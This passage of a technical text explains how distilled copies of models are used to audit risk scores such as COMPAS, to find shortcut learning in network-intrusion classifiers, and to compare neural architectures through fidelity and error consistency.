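In known-answer tests, researchers can compare a copy with a formula they wrote or a flaw they planted. Auditors of a commercial risk score usually can't, because the company keeps its formula secret and often refuses queries too. They may have only a file of past cases that lists each person's score, what happened later, and some facts about the person.

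In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) developed a way to audit a score from such a file and tried it on four scores. The first, COMPAS, is a proprietary score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The second is the rating that Lending Club, an online lender, gives the loans it finances. The third is the Chicago police's score for a person's risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or offender. The fourth is a simple formula that other researchers had proposed for predicting whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon.

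### One model of the score and one of the outcome

The method fits two additive models to the same records. The copy learns to reproduce the score, and the outcome model learns to predict what actually happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Because both are sums of curves, the auditor can subtract one model from the other, feature by feature:

difference at value x = copy's curve at x − outcome model's curve at x

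If renting a home adds 0.5 to the risk in the copy and 0.2 in the outcome model, the difference of 0.3 suggests that the original scores renters as riskier than their repayment record warrants. Both models have to be the same type, because a difference between an additive model and a tree might only reflect what each type can represent. Two trees would not work either, since there is no obvious way to subtract one from the other.

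The two models also have to use the same scale. The outcome model's curves are in log-odds, but a company can stretch or compress its scores. In the Chicago data, the rate of shootings is almost flat for scores below 350 and then rises steeply. A feature that moves people from 100 to 300 would look important in a copy of the raw score, even though people with those two scores face about the same risk. Tan and colleagues therefore calibrate such scores by fitting a rising curve that converts each score into the log-odds of the outcome among people with that score. They then train the copy on the converted scores. The Chicago and Lending Club scores needed this step, while the other two were already close to linear in log-odds.

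Calibration assumes that the company meant its scores to track real risk. It also prevents the audit from detecting a score that overstates everyone's risk, because it removes the overstatement before the comparison begins. The audit can still show that a score rates one group too high relative to another.

Some differences between the curves will be noise. To estimate how much, Tan and colleagues repeatedly split the records, train both models on each split, and measure how much the difference varies. Because both models train on the same split, quirks of the sample that affect both curves partly cancel. This gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference at each value of a feature. These intervals tend to be too wide, which makes false alarms less likely. But each covers only one point on the curve, so if an auditor checked 50 independent points with exact 95% intervals, two or three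 would exclude zero by chance.

The file may also lack features that the original uses. Tan and colleagues propose testing for this by checking whether the copy's errors are correlated with the outcome model's. Suppose a score depends on a defendant's employment, which the file omits, and employment also affects reoffending. The copy will then mispredict the scores of people with unusual work histories, and the outcome model will mispredict the same people's chances of reoffending. The test can't detect a missing feature that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome, because such a feature adds only to the copy's errors.

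### Two checks against known scores

The weapon score provides a simple check on distillation because its formula is public. It gives three points if the police stopped someone for carrying a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues used the formula to score 126,457 stops from 2012, each with 40 features. An additive model trained to copy the scores recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of zero. This confirms that distillation works when an additive copy can match the score exactly, which is the easiest case.

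The Chicago score is a harder test. The police released 16 features and said that their model uses only eight of them. Tan and colleagues deliberately gave the copy all 16. It assigned importance to the eight that the police said they used and none to the others, which include race and sex. Those other eight did help the outcome model predict shootings. A copy that had learned to predict shootings would have used them too, so the fact that this one didn't is good evidence that it had learned the score.

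A score can treat racial groups unequally even when the copy's curve for race is flat. If a score counts past arrests and one group has more of them, that group will receive higher scores on average. A copy that also includes past arrests will attribute the whole gap to arrests and leave the curve for race flat. Tan and colleagues recommend including race and sex in the copy even when the original excludes them, because this helps reveal whether the original uses them directly or through features missing from the data file. To measure the overall gap, an auditor also has to compare the groups' average scores.

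The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of four kinds of copy on each score.

| Score | Scale | Linear copy | Additive copy | Additive copy with pair terms | Random forest copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Weapon score | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

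On the Chicago score, the random forest's squared error is about a third lower than the additive copy's. The additive copy found the right features but evidently missed some of the ways the score combines them.

### What the COMPAS audit found

The COMPAS records came from ProPublica, a news organisation that obtained them from Broward County through a public records request. They cover fewer than 7,000 people. Tan and colleagues compared the copy and the outcome model on four features.

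- **Prior offences:** The two curves agree over most of the range.
- **Age:** They agree between 20 and 70. At 18 and 19, the copy gives a low risk, while the outcome model's risk is at or near its highest. They also disagree above 70.
- **Race:** The copy gives African Americans a higher risk than the outcomes suggest, and white people a lower one.
- **Gender:** The copy gives women a higher risk than the outcomes suggest, and men a lower one.

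The evidence is thinner for some of these groups. Only 3% of the people in the file are between 18 and 20, 0.5% are over 70, and 19% are women. Tan and colleagues suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that COMPAS may be too simple for the youngest defendants. In the outcome data, being very young interacts strongly with gender, the seriousness of the charge and the length of stay. If COMPAS can't represent those interactions, it may compensate by lowering the score of every very young defendant.

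The larger problem is that none of the copies matches COMPAS well. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, a copy that gave everyone the average score would have an error of 2.87. A copy with an error of 2 would then reproduce only about half of the variation in the scores.

Insufficient capacity is an unlikely explanation, because the random forest does no better than the additive copy, and the linear copy is nearly as good. A shortage of training data is also an unlikely explanation. Tan and colleagues found another 3,000 people in the file with COMPAS scores but no recorded outcomes, and adding them to the copy's training data reduced its error only from 2.00 to 1.98. Cutting the training data to 1,000 people raised the error only to 2.1.

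Missing features would explain the pattern, and the test supports this. The correlation between the two models' errors is between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and zero or very close to it for the other three scores. A result near zero is correct for the Chicago and weapon scores, because the files contain the features those scores are known to use. Tan and colleagues do not report the opposite check, deleting a feature that a score uses to see whether the test detects its absence. The COMPAS correlation is also weak. It suggests that something relevant is missing but doesn't show how much of the copy's error is due to it.

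The COMPAS curves can reflect the effects of features missing from the data. Suppose COMPAS ignores race but adds two points for a questionnaire answer that the data omit. If 60% of one racial group and 30% of another give this answer, and the groups are otherwise alike, a copy trained without it will attribute a 0.6-point difference between the groups to race. An auditor who read only the copy would wrongly conclude that COMPAS uses race.

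Comparing the copy with the outcome model offers some protection, because both models lack the answer. If two points is the right weight for the answer, as in COMPAS, the outcome model will also assign the equivalent of 0.6 points to race, and the difference will be zero. If the right weight is one point, the outcome model will assign 0.3, and the difference will be 0.3. A difference between the curves for race suggests that COMPAS gives too much weight to race or to something that correlates with race, but the auditor can't tell which.

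The race and gender findings therefore still hold as descriptions of the scores. Among people with similar recorded histories, COMPAS rated African Americans higher, relative to white people, than the recorded outcomes justify. Neither finding shows which inputs COMPAS uses or how it weighs them. The agreement on prior offences doesn't show that COMPAS weighs these correctly, since that curve can also absorb the effect of missing features. Tan and colleagues note that the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect historical discrimination against African Americans, in which case the comparison would understate the problem.

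### A lag in Lending Club's ratings

For Lending Club, Tan and colleagues used matured loans from 2007 to 2011, so they knew which borrowers had defaulted. In the outcome model's pair term for loan year and home ownership, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime crisis, than from 2009 onward. The copy showed the same pattern but a much smaller effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club updated its model cautiously and so lagged behind the economy.

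The outcome model has the advantage of hindsight, however. It learned from defaults that happened after Lending Club had rated the loans, so even a lender that updated its model every day would have underestimated the effect of the crisis at first. The difference shows that the ratings did not fully reflect the risk of lending to people with mortgages in those years. To find out whether the company was slow to react, an auditor would need to compare its ratings with those of a model trained only on what was known at the time. (The next section looks at a separate neural network that other researchers trained on Lending Club data.)

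### Looking for shortcuts in network security

Auditors who can query a classifier, change its inputs and retrain it can also test what the copy suggests. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, did this with published research classifiers that detect attacks or identify types of internet traffic. Many such classifiers score almost perfectly on test data from the same source as their training data. Jacobs and colleagues suspected that some relied on shortcuts, features that predict the right answer only because of how the data was collected.

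Their program, Trustee, extracts a decision-tree copy as follows. The numbers are the starting values they recommend.

1. Have the original label its own training data.
2. Draw 30% of these cases at random, fit a tree to some of them, and test it on the rest.
3. Add the cases that the tree got wrong to the pool again, with the original's labels, so that later trees are more likely to learn from them.
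4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 fifty times, and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
5. Prune this tree to the ten branches that classify the most cases.
6. Repeat the whole process ten times, and return the tree that agrees most often with the other nine.

TREPAN limits the size of the tree as it grows, but Trustee grows a large tree and then prunes it. Trustee also uses only existing data, while TREPAN generates extra query points. For classifiers, Jacobs and colleagues measure fidelity with the F1 score, treating the original model's labels as correct. The score combines precision (for example, the share of the tree's "attack" labels that are correct) with recall.

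The last step is needed because a single run can give an unusual tree. When Jacobs and colleagues ran the program 50 times on one classifier without this step, most trees made very similar decisions, but a few agreed with the others on only about 80% of cases. Trustee then reports which features the chosen tree uses and how their values are distributed. An expert still has to decide whether a feature is a shortcut. A tree with very few tests may also mean that the problem is easy and doesn't need a complicated classifier.

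The study covers seven cases, and fidelity was at least 0.99 in each before any heavy pruning. Four include follow-up experiments on the original classifier.

#### Encrypted traffic

The first classifier is a neural network that reads the first 784 bytes of each session to distinguish virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic. Trustee returned a decision tree with only three tests, on bytes 43, 47 and 49. The tree matched every decision the network made on the test data.

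Jacobs and colleagues looked up what those bytes contain. All the non-VPN recordings included a header with the addresses of the machines involved, but about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked it, which shifted the later bytes. Byte 49 therefore gives the type of internet protocol in most VPN samples and part of a machine's address in the other samples. The tree was separating two recording formats using bytes unrelated to encryption.

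They then changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to imitate non-VPN traffic. By the tree's rules, the network should have misclassified every VPN sample, but its F1 score stayed at 0.955. The score fell only when they altered much longer stretches. It dropped to 0.856 with random values in bytes 32 to 63, and to 0.398, little better than guessing, with the first 128 bytes altered.

The tree therefore showed the kind of shortcut the network used, but not the exact bytes. The network could use many bytes in the headers and didn't need the three in the tree. On the original test data, all these bytes gave the same answer, like home and savings in the lender's records. A tree that used any few of them could therefore have perfect fidelity on that data, and only the altered samples could show how it differed from the network.

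*Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026), a more recent analysis of the same VPN dataset, supports the general diagnosis. It finds that classifiers can do well on the dataset by learning which ports and protocols each application uses, without learning anything from the content of the traffic. How well this works varies by application.

#### Heartbleed attacks

The second classifier is a random forest that recognises 13 kinds of attack from 78 features. One of these attacks, Heartbleed, tricks a server into sending back private data from its memory. The full decision tree distilled from the forest had 899 nodes, far too many to read, so Jacobs and colleagues pruned it to three branches. Its first test identified every Heartbleed attack by the size of the server's largest reply. When they removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well. The attacker in the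 training data had never closed the connection between messages, which made those times unusually long.

They then created 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection after each theft. The replies were about as large as before, but the times were much shorter, and the forest missed all 1,000 attacks.

This shows that the forest had learned an accident of the training data, as Jacobs and colleagues argue. But no one could have predicted the failure from the pruned tree. Its first test uses only the size of the largest reply, which hardly changed, so the tree should have detected the new attacks that the forest missed. The researchers found the feature that mattered only when they removed the first one and looked again.

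#### Attacks in general

The third classifier uses 4,480 features, one for each bit in the headers of a connection's first five packets, and has an F1 score of 0.999. The top of the decision tree distilled from it relies on the TTL, a counter that the sending computer's operating system sets and each router on the way lowers by one. In the training data, the attacks came from outside the network and the ordinary traffic from inside, so the TTL revealed which connections were attacks.

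Removing the counter hardly helped. Jacobs and colleagues kept deleting important features and retraining until only one group of optional header bits was left, and the classifier still reached 0.990. The data had so many features and so little variety that another shortcut was always available.

They also tried the classifier on 12 hours of real traffic from a university campus, where its average F1 score was 0.282. It recognised none of the 1,344 attempts to overload a server and about 14% of the port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for ways in. The tree did help to explain the missed port scans. One of its branches identified a port scan by the absence of a second packet, but most scans on the campus sent one.

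#### Infected devices

The fourth classifier, Kitsune, combines many small neural networks into an anomaly score. Jacobs and colleagues studied its response to Mirai, a program that takes over household devices and uses them for attacks. A decision tree pruned to three branches reproduced 94% of the variation in the score using only the number of packets a device had sent over two recent periods.

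To test whether Kitsune relied on traffic volume, Jacobs and colleagues spread the infected devices' scanning messages out over time without changing their order. The anomaly scores fell into the range of ordinary traffic, as the tree had predicted, although the change also produced a few unexplained high scores for harmless traffic. An earlier study had already shown that a simple statistical rule could detect this attack almost as well as Kitsune.

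The copy led the researchers to a real weakness in all four cases, but its rules correctly predicted the original's response to changed inputs in only some of them. Without the follow-up experiments, a reader of the VPN tree would have believed that the network depends on three particular bytes. Jacobs and colleagues' three other cases concern operating systems, household devices and video streaming, and they describe the weaknesses there only as likely or potential.

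### Using the copy to collect better data

*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) tests whether Trustee's findings help improve a classifier. The researchers trained four types of classifier on data from a campus network to detect attackers who guess passwords, then tested them on traffic between commercial cloud services. After each round, they looked for a shortcut in the tree copies and changed how they collected the training data. The table gives the F1 scores on the cloud traffic.

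| Classifier | Original data | After first change | After second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| TabNet (a neural network for tables) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

All four classifiers scored perfectly on the original training data, and all four trees began with the same test of the TTL counter. Almost all the computers that produced harmless traffic had the same TTL because of how the campus network was laid out. The researchers then used a wider mix of computers, but the new trees revealed another shortcut, the amount of data the server would initially accept. They next made the attacking program open a new connection for each guess and added more varied harmless traffic. The resulting trees showed no obvious shortcut, and all four classifiers did well on the cloud traffic.

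Collecting more data without reading the trees brought no classifier above 0.82. Deleting the suspicious features raised two classifiers to about 0.9 but left the others at 0.58 and 0.63. This result is better evidence of a copy's value than high fidelity is, because the researchers acted on the explanation and the classifiers improved in a setting that wasn't used to build the copies. It doesn't show that a global copy was necessary, though, because the researchers found the same two shortcuts when they applied the local methods LIME and SHAP (which uses Shapley values) to samples of the traffic.

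*Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) finds that Trustee and SHAP give conflicting explanations for most of the attack detectors it examines. Some of those detectors are much easier than others to explain with a readable tree. When two methods identify different features, an analyst can resolve the disagreement as Jacobs and colleagues did, by changing each feature and seeing how the original model's output responds.

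In January 2025, largely the same team extended the study to nine classifiers from eight papers. In *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues report that none of the nine is credible. They call a classifier credible if it works in new settings and people can understand its decisions. They trace every failure to the training data. The two added classifiers are recent transformers, the design behind modern language models, so the problem also affects newer classifiers.

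Their article is an editorial note that was not peer reviewed. The nine classifiers are not a random sample, because the team chose the papers through an informal survey and could examine only those with public code and data. Willinger and colleagues also acknowledge that a decision tree can't imitate every classifier adequately. Even so, it is striking that all nine classifiers failed, since the papers all reported nearly perfect scores and some have thousands of citations.

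New detectors now include tree copies. *UNAD+* (2026), a system for recognising unknown attacks, uses a tree copy of its random forest as a general explanation and extracts rules from it. Its evaluation checks the copy's fidelity and whether the explanations seem plausible. The VPN case shows that these two checks are not enough, because the tree there had perfect fidelity but relied on bytes that the network did not need.

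### A bank's mortgage model

Banks also have a regulatory reason to copy their own classifiers. *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring* (Unceta, Nin and Pujol, 2018) describes the problem at BBVA, a Spanish bank, and reports that financial regulators expect a bank to be able to show a model's coefficients and the importance of each variable, and expect both to make sense to a human expert. This is one reason lenders favour logistic regression. But analysts often improve a logistic regression by first combining the raw facts about an applicant into complicated new variables, which makes the model hard to explain even though its formula is simple.

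The researchers used 1,328 mortgages that BBVA granted in Mexico in 2015 to people who were not already its customers. The bank had considered all of them creditworthy, and 1,025 (77%) repaid. Each record has 19 features. They tried two approaches:

- Train a logistic regression on six variables, four of which they constructed from the raw features, and copy the whole process with a tree that uses the 19 raw features. The original had an accuracy of 0.77 on the test loans and the copy 0.71.
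- Train gradient-boosted trees directly on the 19 features and copy them with a single tree. The original had an accuracy of 0.79 and the copy 0.74.

The simplest possible rule, predicting that everyone will repay, is right for 77% of the loans. The logistic regression is no more accurate than this rule, and both copies are less accurate. The gradient-boosted trees are more accurate by two percentage points, or about five of the roughly 266 test loans, which could easily be luck.

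Accuracy is a poor measure here because a bank loses far more from a default than from turning away a good customer, and the simple rule never catches a default. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.74 could still be valuable if it caught many defaults. Judging this requires each model's recall for defaulters, which Unceta and colleagues don't report.

In their later paper on copying, Unceta and colleagues present the copies as an improvement on ordinary trees because a tree trained directly on the repayment records had an accuracy of only 0.69. A single-leaf tree that always predicts "will repay" would have scored 0.77, so the directly trained tree was far from the best available, and beating it is weak evidence that the copies improve on ordinary trees.

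Fidelity is a second reason for caution. In the first approach, the copy, which is the mortgage tree mentioned earlier, disagreed with the original on 3.5% of the synthetic points but 15% of the test loans. In the second approach, the disagreement was 9% on both. Unceta and colleagues expect that more synthetic points, especially near the decision boundary, would narrow the gap in the first approach. Points that resemble real applicants might help more.

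A fidelity of 85% or 91% is also hard to interpret for these loans, because Unceta and colleagues do not report how often the original models predicted default. If those models rarely did, a copy that approved everyone might match them about as well.

The copies also may not be readable, because Unceta and colleagues set no limit on the size of the trees. They instead rank the second tree's features by importance and find that the same features matter most in the original. The ranking may help to answer a regulator's question about important variables, but the bank could have obtained the same ranking from the original, as the researchers did for their comparison.

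Whether the copy can satisfy such a regulator depends on how the bank uses it. Unceta and colleagues propose replacing the original with the copy. The copy's rules then explain every decision correctly because the bank uses them to make the decisions, but the copy must also predict defaults well enough. If the bank keeps using the original and uses the copy only to explain it, the copy would disagree with the original on 90 to 150 of every 1,000 applicants, at the rates measured on the test loans. When the original refuses an applicant whom the copy approves, the copy contains no reason for the refusal.

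## Comparing architectures through their copies

Engineers who build a neural network have to choose its architecture, which is the number and type of its layers and the connections between them. They may want to know whether a simpler architecture would make the same decisions as a complicated one. Copying seems to offer a test, because it searches one family of models for the closest match to a decision function from another. If a simple network can copy a complicated one, perhaps the extra complexity makes little difference.

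Unceta and colleagues propose using copies to compare architectures in a preprint of their paper on copying. They trained a classifier to predict loan defaults, copied it into a different architecture, and concluded that the two architectures have "very similar operation points".

### Thresholds and operating points

Most classifiers calculate a score and compare it with a threshold. Suppose a network gives each loan a risk score from 0 to 100, and the lender labels the loan "bad" if the score is above the threshold. Five loans that later defaulted scored 90, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and five that the borrowers repaid scored 70, 50, 30, 15 and 10. The table shows how the threshold affects the recall for each class, which is the share of loans in that class that the classifier labels correctly.

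| Threshold | Recall for bad loans | Recall for good loans | Accuracy if 8% of loans are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 20% | 100% | 94% |
| 65 | 40% | 80% | 77% |
| 45 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 25 | 80% | 40% | 43% |

Each row is an operating point, a balance between the two recalls. The network and its scores are the same in every row, and only the threshold, which the lender chooses, changes.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all the operating points of one set of scores. The vertical axis shows the recall for bad loans, and the horizontal axis the share of good loans that the classifier labels "bad". The AUC, which the physicists used to compare jet classifiers, is the area under this curve. Here it is 0.76, because the bad loan has the higher score in 19 of the 25 pairs of one bad and one good loan.

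If a classifier labels loans at random, its recalls for good and bad loans add up to 100%. For example, if it labels 30% of loans bad, it correctly labels 30% of the bad loans and 70% of the good ones. The recalls in each row of the table add up to 120%, so this network does better than chance by the same margin at all four thresholds.

Accuracy, by contrast, falls from 94% to 43% down the table, because the lower thresholds misclassify more good loans, which are much more common than bad ones. As with BBVA's mortgages, a rule that classified every loan as good would look accurate, at 92%.

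### The Lending Club copy

Unceta and colleagues trained their own classifier on the loan records that Lending Club published for 2007 to 2015, whereas the audit in the previous section examined the company's ratings. After cleaning, the data covered 887,379 loans with 50 features each. The researchers labelled a loan "bad" if the borrower had defaulted or was late, or if the lender had written the loan off. Bad loans made up 8% of the total.

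The original was a densely connected network, in which each layer receives the outputs of all the earlier layers. It had five hidden layers of 256, 128, 64, 32 and 16 units. Because bad loans were rare, Unceta and colleagues trained it on batches with equal numbers of good and bad loans. They then chose the operating point at which the recalls for good and bad loans were closest. The network had an accuracy of 0.63, with a recall of 0.59 for bad loans and 0.63 for good ones.

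The copy was a plain network with five layers of the same widths, each connected only to the next. It learned from the original's hard labels for synthetic loans. Its accuracy averaged 0.63, with a spread of 0.07 between runs.

The experiment was mainly meant to produce a classifier that could keep learning as new loans arrived. After training on a few hundred real examples, the copy reached a recall of 59% for both classes. Unceta and colleagues offer their further conclusion, about architectures, as an example of how copies can serve as an analysis tool. The abstract of the September 2020 IEEE Access version presents the practical cases only as evidence that copying can improve existing classifiers and add new features to them.

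### Do the two operating points match?

Unceta and colleagues report that the copy recovered the original's recall for one class but lost around 20% for the other. If recall and accuracy were measured on similar loans, the loss must have been on the bad loans. Good loans make up 92% of the data, so if their recall had fallen by a fifth, from 0.63 to 0.50, the copy's accuracy would have dropped to about 0.51, but it averaged 0.63.

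The copy caught about 47% of the bad loans if the 20% is relative to the original's recall, or about 39% if it means 20 percentage points. For accuracy to stay at 0.63, the copy's recall for good loans must then have been 0.64 or 0.65.

The original's two recalls add up to 1.22, which is 0.22 more than random labelling would give. The copy's add up to about 1.12 on the first reading and 1.04 on the second, so it kept either about half of the original's advantage over chance or only about a fifth. These figures are estimates from rounded averages, but on either reading the copy has a clearly worse operating point for the loans the classifier is meant to find. The copy could not match the original's balance between the two recalls without better scores, unless a different threshold happened to give a better point on its curve.

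### Do they make the same decisions?

Two networks can have identical operating points and still disagree on most loans. At a threshold of 45, the network in the table catches three of the five bad loans. A second network with the same recall could catch a different three, with only one in common, so the two would disagree on four bad loans. They could also disagree on four of the five good loans, for a total of eight out of ten. By the same reasoning, two classifiers that both had the Lending Club original's recalls could disagree on anywhere from none of the loans to 75% of them.

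Unceta and colleagues did measure agreement between the original and the copy in the loan-default example from the theory section. The two disagreed on 45% of the training data, with a spread of 0.07 between runs. That is barely better than the 46.6% expected from two classifiers that each have an accuracy of 0.63 and make their mistakes independently. Both would be right on 0.63 × 0.63, or 39.7%, of the loans and both wrong on 0.37 × 0.37, or 13.7%, so they would agree on 53.4% and disagree on the rest.

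A useless copy that called every loan "good" would have done better. At the reported recalls, the original classifier labels about 61% of the loans "good", so that copy would disagree with it on about 39%.

The copy disagreed with the original on only 4.2% of synthetic loans. As with the chess positions in the benchmark experiments, the gap between this rate and the rate on real cases suggests that the choice of query points caused much of the disagreement on real cases. The experiment therefore isn't good evidence about whether the two architectures behave differently on loans.

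### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this comparison with chance into a measure called error consistency. They developed it to find out whether neural networks and people make mistakes on the same images. For two classifiers with accuracies a₁ and a₂,

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

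Agreement here means that both classifiers are right or both are wrong. With two classes, this is the same as fidelity. With more than two, the classifiers can both be wrong and still give different answers, so fidelity is lower.

An error consistency of 1 means that the classifiers get exactly the same cases right, and zero means that they overlap no more than their accuracies would produce by chance. For the Lending Club networks, it is (0.55 − 0.534) / (1 − 0.534), or about 0.03. Lowering the disagreement rate by one spread gives about 0.18, and raising it by one spread gives about −0.12. Unceta and colleagues do not report this measure, so these values are calculated from their averages and can differ from the average over individual runs.

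When two classifiers are equally accurate, their error consistency can be interpreted as the share of cases on which one copies the other's answer, assuming it makes its mistakes independently on the rest. On real loans, the Lending Club copy agreed with its original about as often as a classifier that copied 3% of the original's answers and decided the rest independently.

Geirhos and colleagues found that image-recognition networks with different architectures made remarkably consistent errors, while the consistency between networks and people was little above chance. Networks trained separately on the same task can therefore be wrong on many of the same cases without one having copied the other. An analyst who finds an error consistency of 0.4 between an original and a copy has to compare it with the value for two separately trained networks, rather than with zero.

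The maximum error consistency also depends on the two classifiers' accuracies. A classifier with an accuracy of 95% and another with 75% can agree on at most 80% of cases. Since they would agree on 72.5% by chance, their error consistency can't exceed 0.27. A low value may mean only that one classifier is much more accurate than the other.

### A copy inherits its original's threshold

If the Lending Club copy had matched the original perfectly, that would show that a plain network can express the densely connected network's decision function at the chosen threshold. It would not show that plain networks tend towards the same operating point, because the copy learned that point from the original's labels.

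If Unceta and colleagues had chosen a lower threshold for the original model, it would have caught more bad loans and misclassified more good ones. Its hard labels for the synthetic loans would also have changed, so the copy would have learned a different balance of recalls, even with both architectures unchanged.

Training also affects a network's operating point. Without the balanced batches, a network with an ordinary threshold might have called almost every loan good, since 92% of loans are. A few hundred real examples were later enough to change the copy's recall for bad loans substantially, although its architecture stayed the same, which also suggests that the operating point moves easily.

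Comparing whole ROC curves avoids the choice of a threshold, but this is difficult when the copy is trained on hard labels. These labels show which side of the threshold the original places each input on, but not how far away. Training on them therefore doesn't ensure that the copy's scores rank inputs on the same side of the threshold in the same order as the original's. To compare the curves, an analyst needs to train the copy on soft labels or train a separate copy at each of several thresholds.

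Two networks with identical curves can still rank the loans differently. An analyst who has both sets of scores can check for this using decision ordering, which Faucett and colleagues used for jets. If only labels are available, the analyst can do a similar check by comparing the two networks' labels loan by loan at matched operating points.

### The missing comparisons

Two more networks would make the Lending Club experiment much more informative. The first is a network with the second architecture, trained directly on the real loans with the same balanced batches and the same rule for choosing the threshold. Its operating point would show where the second architecture ends up without the original's labels. Its agreement with the original would be a realistic baseline for judging the copy. If this network already agreed with the original on 80% of the loans, a copy with a fidelity of 80%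 would have gained no fidelity from the original's labels.

The other copy is densely connected and trained on the same synthetic loans as the plain one. It has the same capacity as the original, so any disagreement between them must come from the query points or the training. If it also disagreed with the original on 45% of the real loans, the plain copy's failure would not be evidence against plain networks. If it disagreed on only 5%, the architecture would be a much more likely explanation for the difference between the copies.

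Both comparisons need several runs because training starts from random weights, and two networks of the same architecture usually learn somewhat different decision functions. The difference between architectures has to exceed this variation before anyone can attribute it to the connections between layers.

### When a network can't copy its own kind

A copy in the original's own architecture is worth testing. A perfect match certainly exists, but Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that training often fails to find it.

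They began with a case where copying works. They trained a small network on 200 handwritten digits, and it reached about 85% accuracy. They then trained a network of the same design on the original's soft labels for 60,000 digits and up to 698,000 more images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99% of the test digits.

The result was different for ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Stanton and colleagues added up to 50,000 synthetic images to the copy's training data. The copy's fidelity on test photographs rose with the number of images but stayed below 80%. With fewer synthetic images, the copy was more accurate than the original. It lost this advantage as its fidelity improved, because it could outperform the original only by disagreeing with it.

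Stanton and colleagues tested several possible causes of the failure. Insufficient capacity could not explain why a copy with the original's own architecture failed. When the original was a group of networks, doubling the copy's depth raised fidelity by only two or three percentage points. Altering the photographs to make the query points more varied also helped only a little. For an original that averaged five networks, the best of these methods reached 86% fidelity, while using photographs the original had never seen reached about 85%.

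The main problem was that the copy didn't match the original even on its own training images. In the experiment with 50,000 synthetic images, agreement on the training data was 95%. When Stanton and colleagues rotated, flipped and recoloured the images, it fell to 60% for a copy of a single network. Yet training on the altered images gave better agreement on the test photographs than some methods with higher training agreement. More varied images provide more information about the original, but they also make its outputs harder to fit.

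Stanton and colleagues ran a more direct test on a smaller network, ResNet-20. After the usual 300 passes through the data, the copy agreed with the original on 79% of its training images. After 5,000 passes, it agreed on only 83%. They then started the copy from a weighted mixture of random weights and the original's final weights. When the original contributed 25% or less, the trained copy still matched poorly. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Weights that perfectly reproduced the original therefore existed, but training from a random start did not find them.

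Starting the copy from the same initial weights as the original made no difference. Fidelity on the test photographs was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from a fresh random start.

For deep networks, high disagreement on the fitting points may well be due to poor fitting rather than a lack of capacity. If a plain network disagrees with ResNet-56 on a fifth of the photographs, its lack of skip connections may not be the cause, because another ResNet-56 fitted in the same way might disagree at least as often.

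### Separating copying from competence

Stanton and colleagues also used a control to measure how much of a copy's agreement comes from the original. They independently trained a second original in the same way, copied it by the same procedure, and tested how often this second copy agreed with the first original. In many of the photograph experiments, it agreed nearly as often as the first original's own copy did. Much of the agreement therefore came from good classifiers giving the same correct answers, not from anything particular to the network under study.

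Comparing copies by fidelity alone can mislead. If three independent models have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%, the first and third can agree on at most 60% of cases, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The second would therefore seem a better copy of the third than the first does, although neither learned anything from it.

Their results on film reviews are a useful contrast to the Lending Club case because both tasks have two classes. Each original contained one, three or five networks that classified reviews as positive or not, and each copy was a single network. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported averages, as they were for Lending Club and TREPAN.

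| Networks in original | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity | Error consistency | Share of original's mistakes reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 0.58 | 65% |
| 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% | 0.66 | 74% |
| 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 0.69 | 77% |

These copies reproduced most of their originals' mistakes, but the Lending Club copy reproduced about 39%, compared with the 37% that a classifier of its accuracy would reproduce by chance. Some of the overlap on the reviews probably comes from misleading texts, such as sarcastic ones, that any network would misread. Only a comparison with an unrelated copy could show how much of the overlap is due to copying.

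*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again copied networks into their own architecture and found that fidelity never reached 100%. On small datasets, copies with higher fidelity tended to gain more accuracy from the process, the reverse of the result for Stanton and colleagues' ResNet-56. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that copying brought a model's responses closer to the original's than ordinary training did, but that fidelity had only a weak and statistically insignificant relation to performance. This study measured fidelity by comparing the wording and meaning of written responses, not by the share of matching classes. The three studies show that the relation between fidelity and accuracy changes with the task and the data, so an analyst has to measure both.

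### What depth and convolution contribute

Researchers had used copies to study architectures before the Lending Club experiment, and their work included a comparison that the experiment lacked. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2014) asked why deep networks, which have many layers, were more accurate than shallow ones. Shallow networks might be unable to express a good enough decision function, or they might be able to express one but fail to find it when they learned from ordinary labels.

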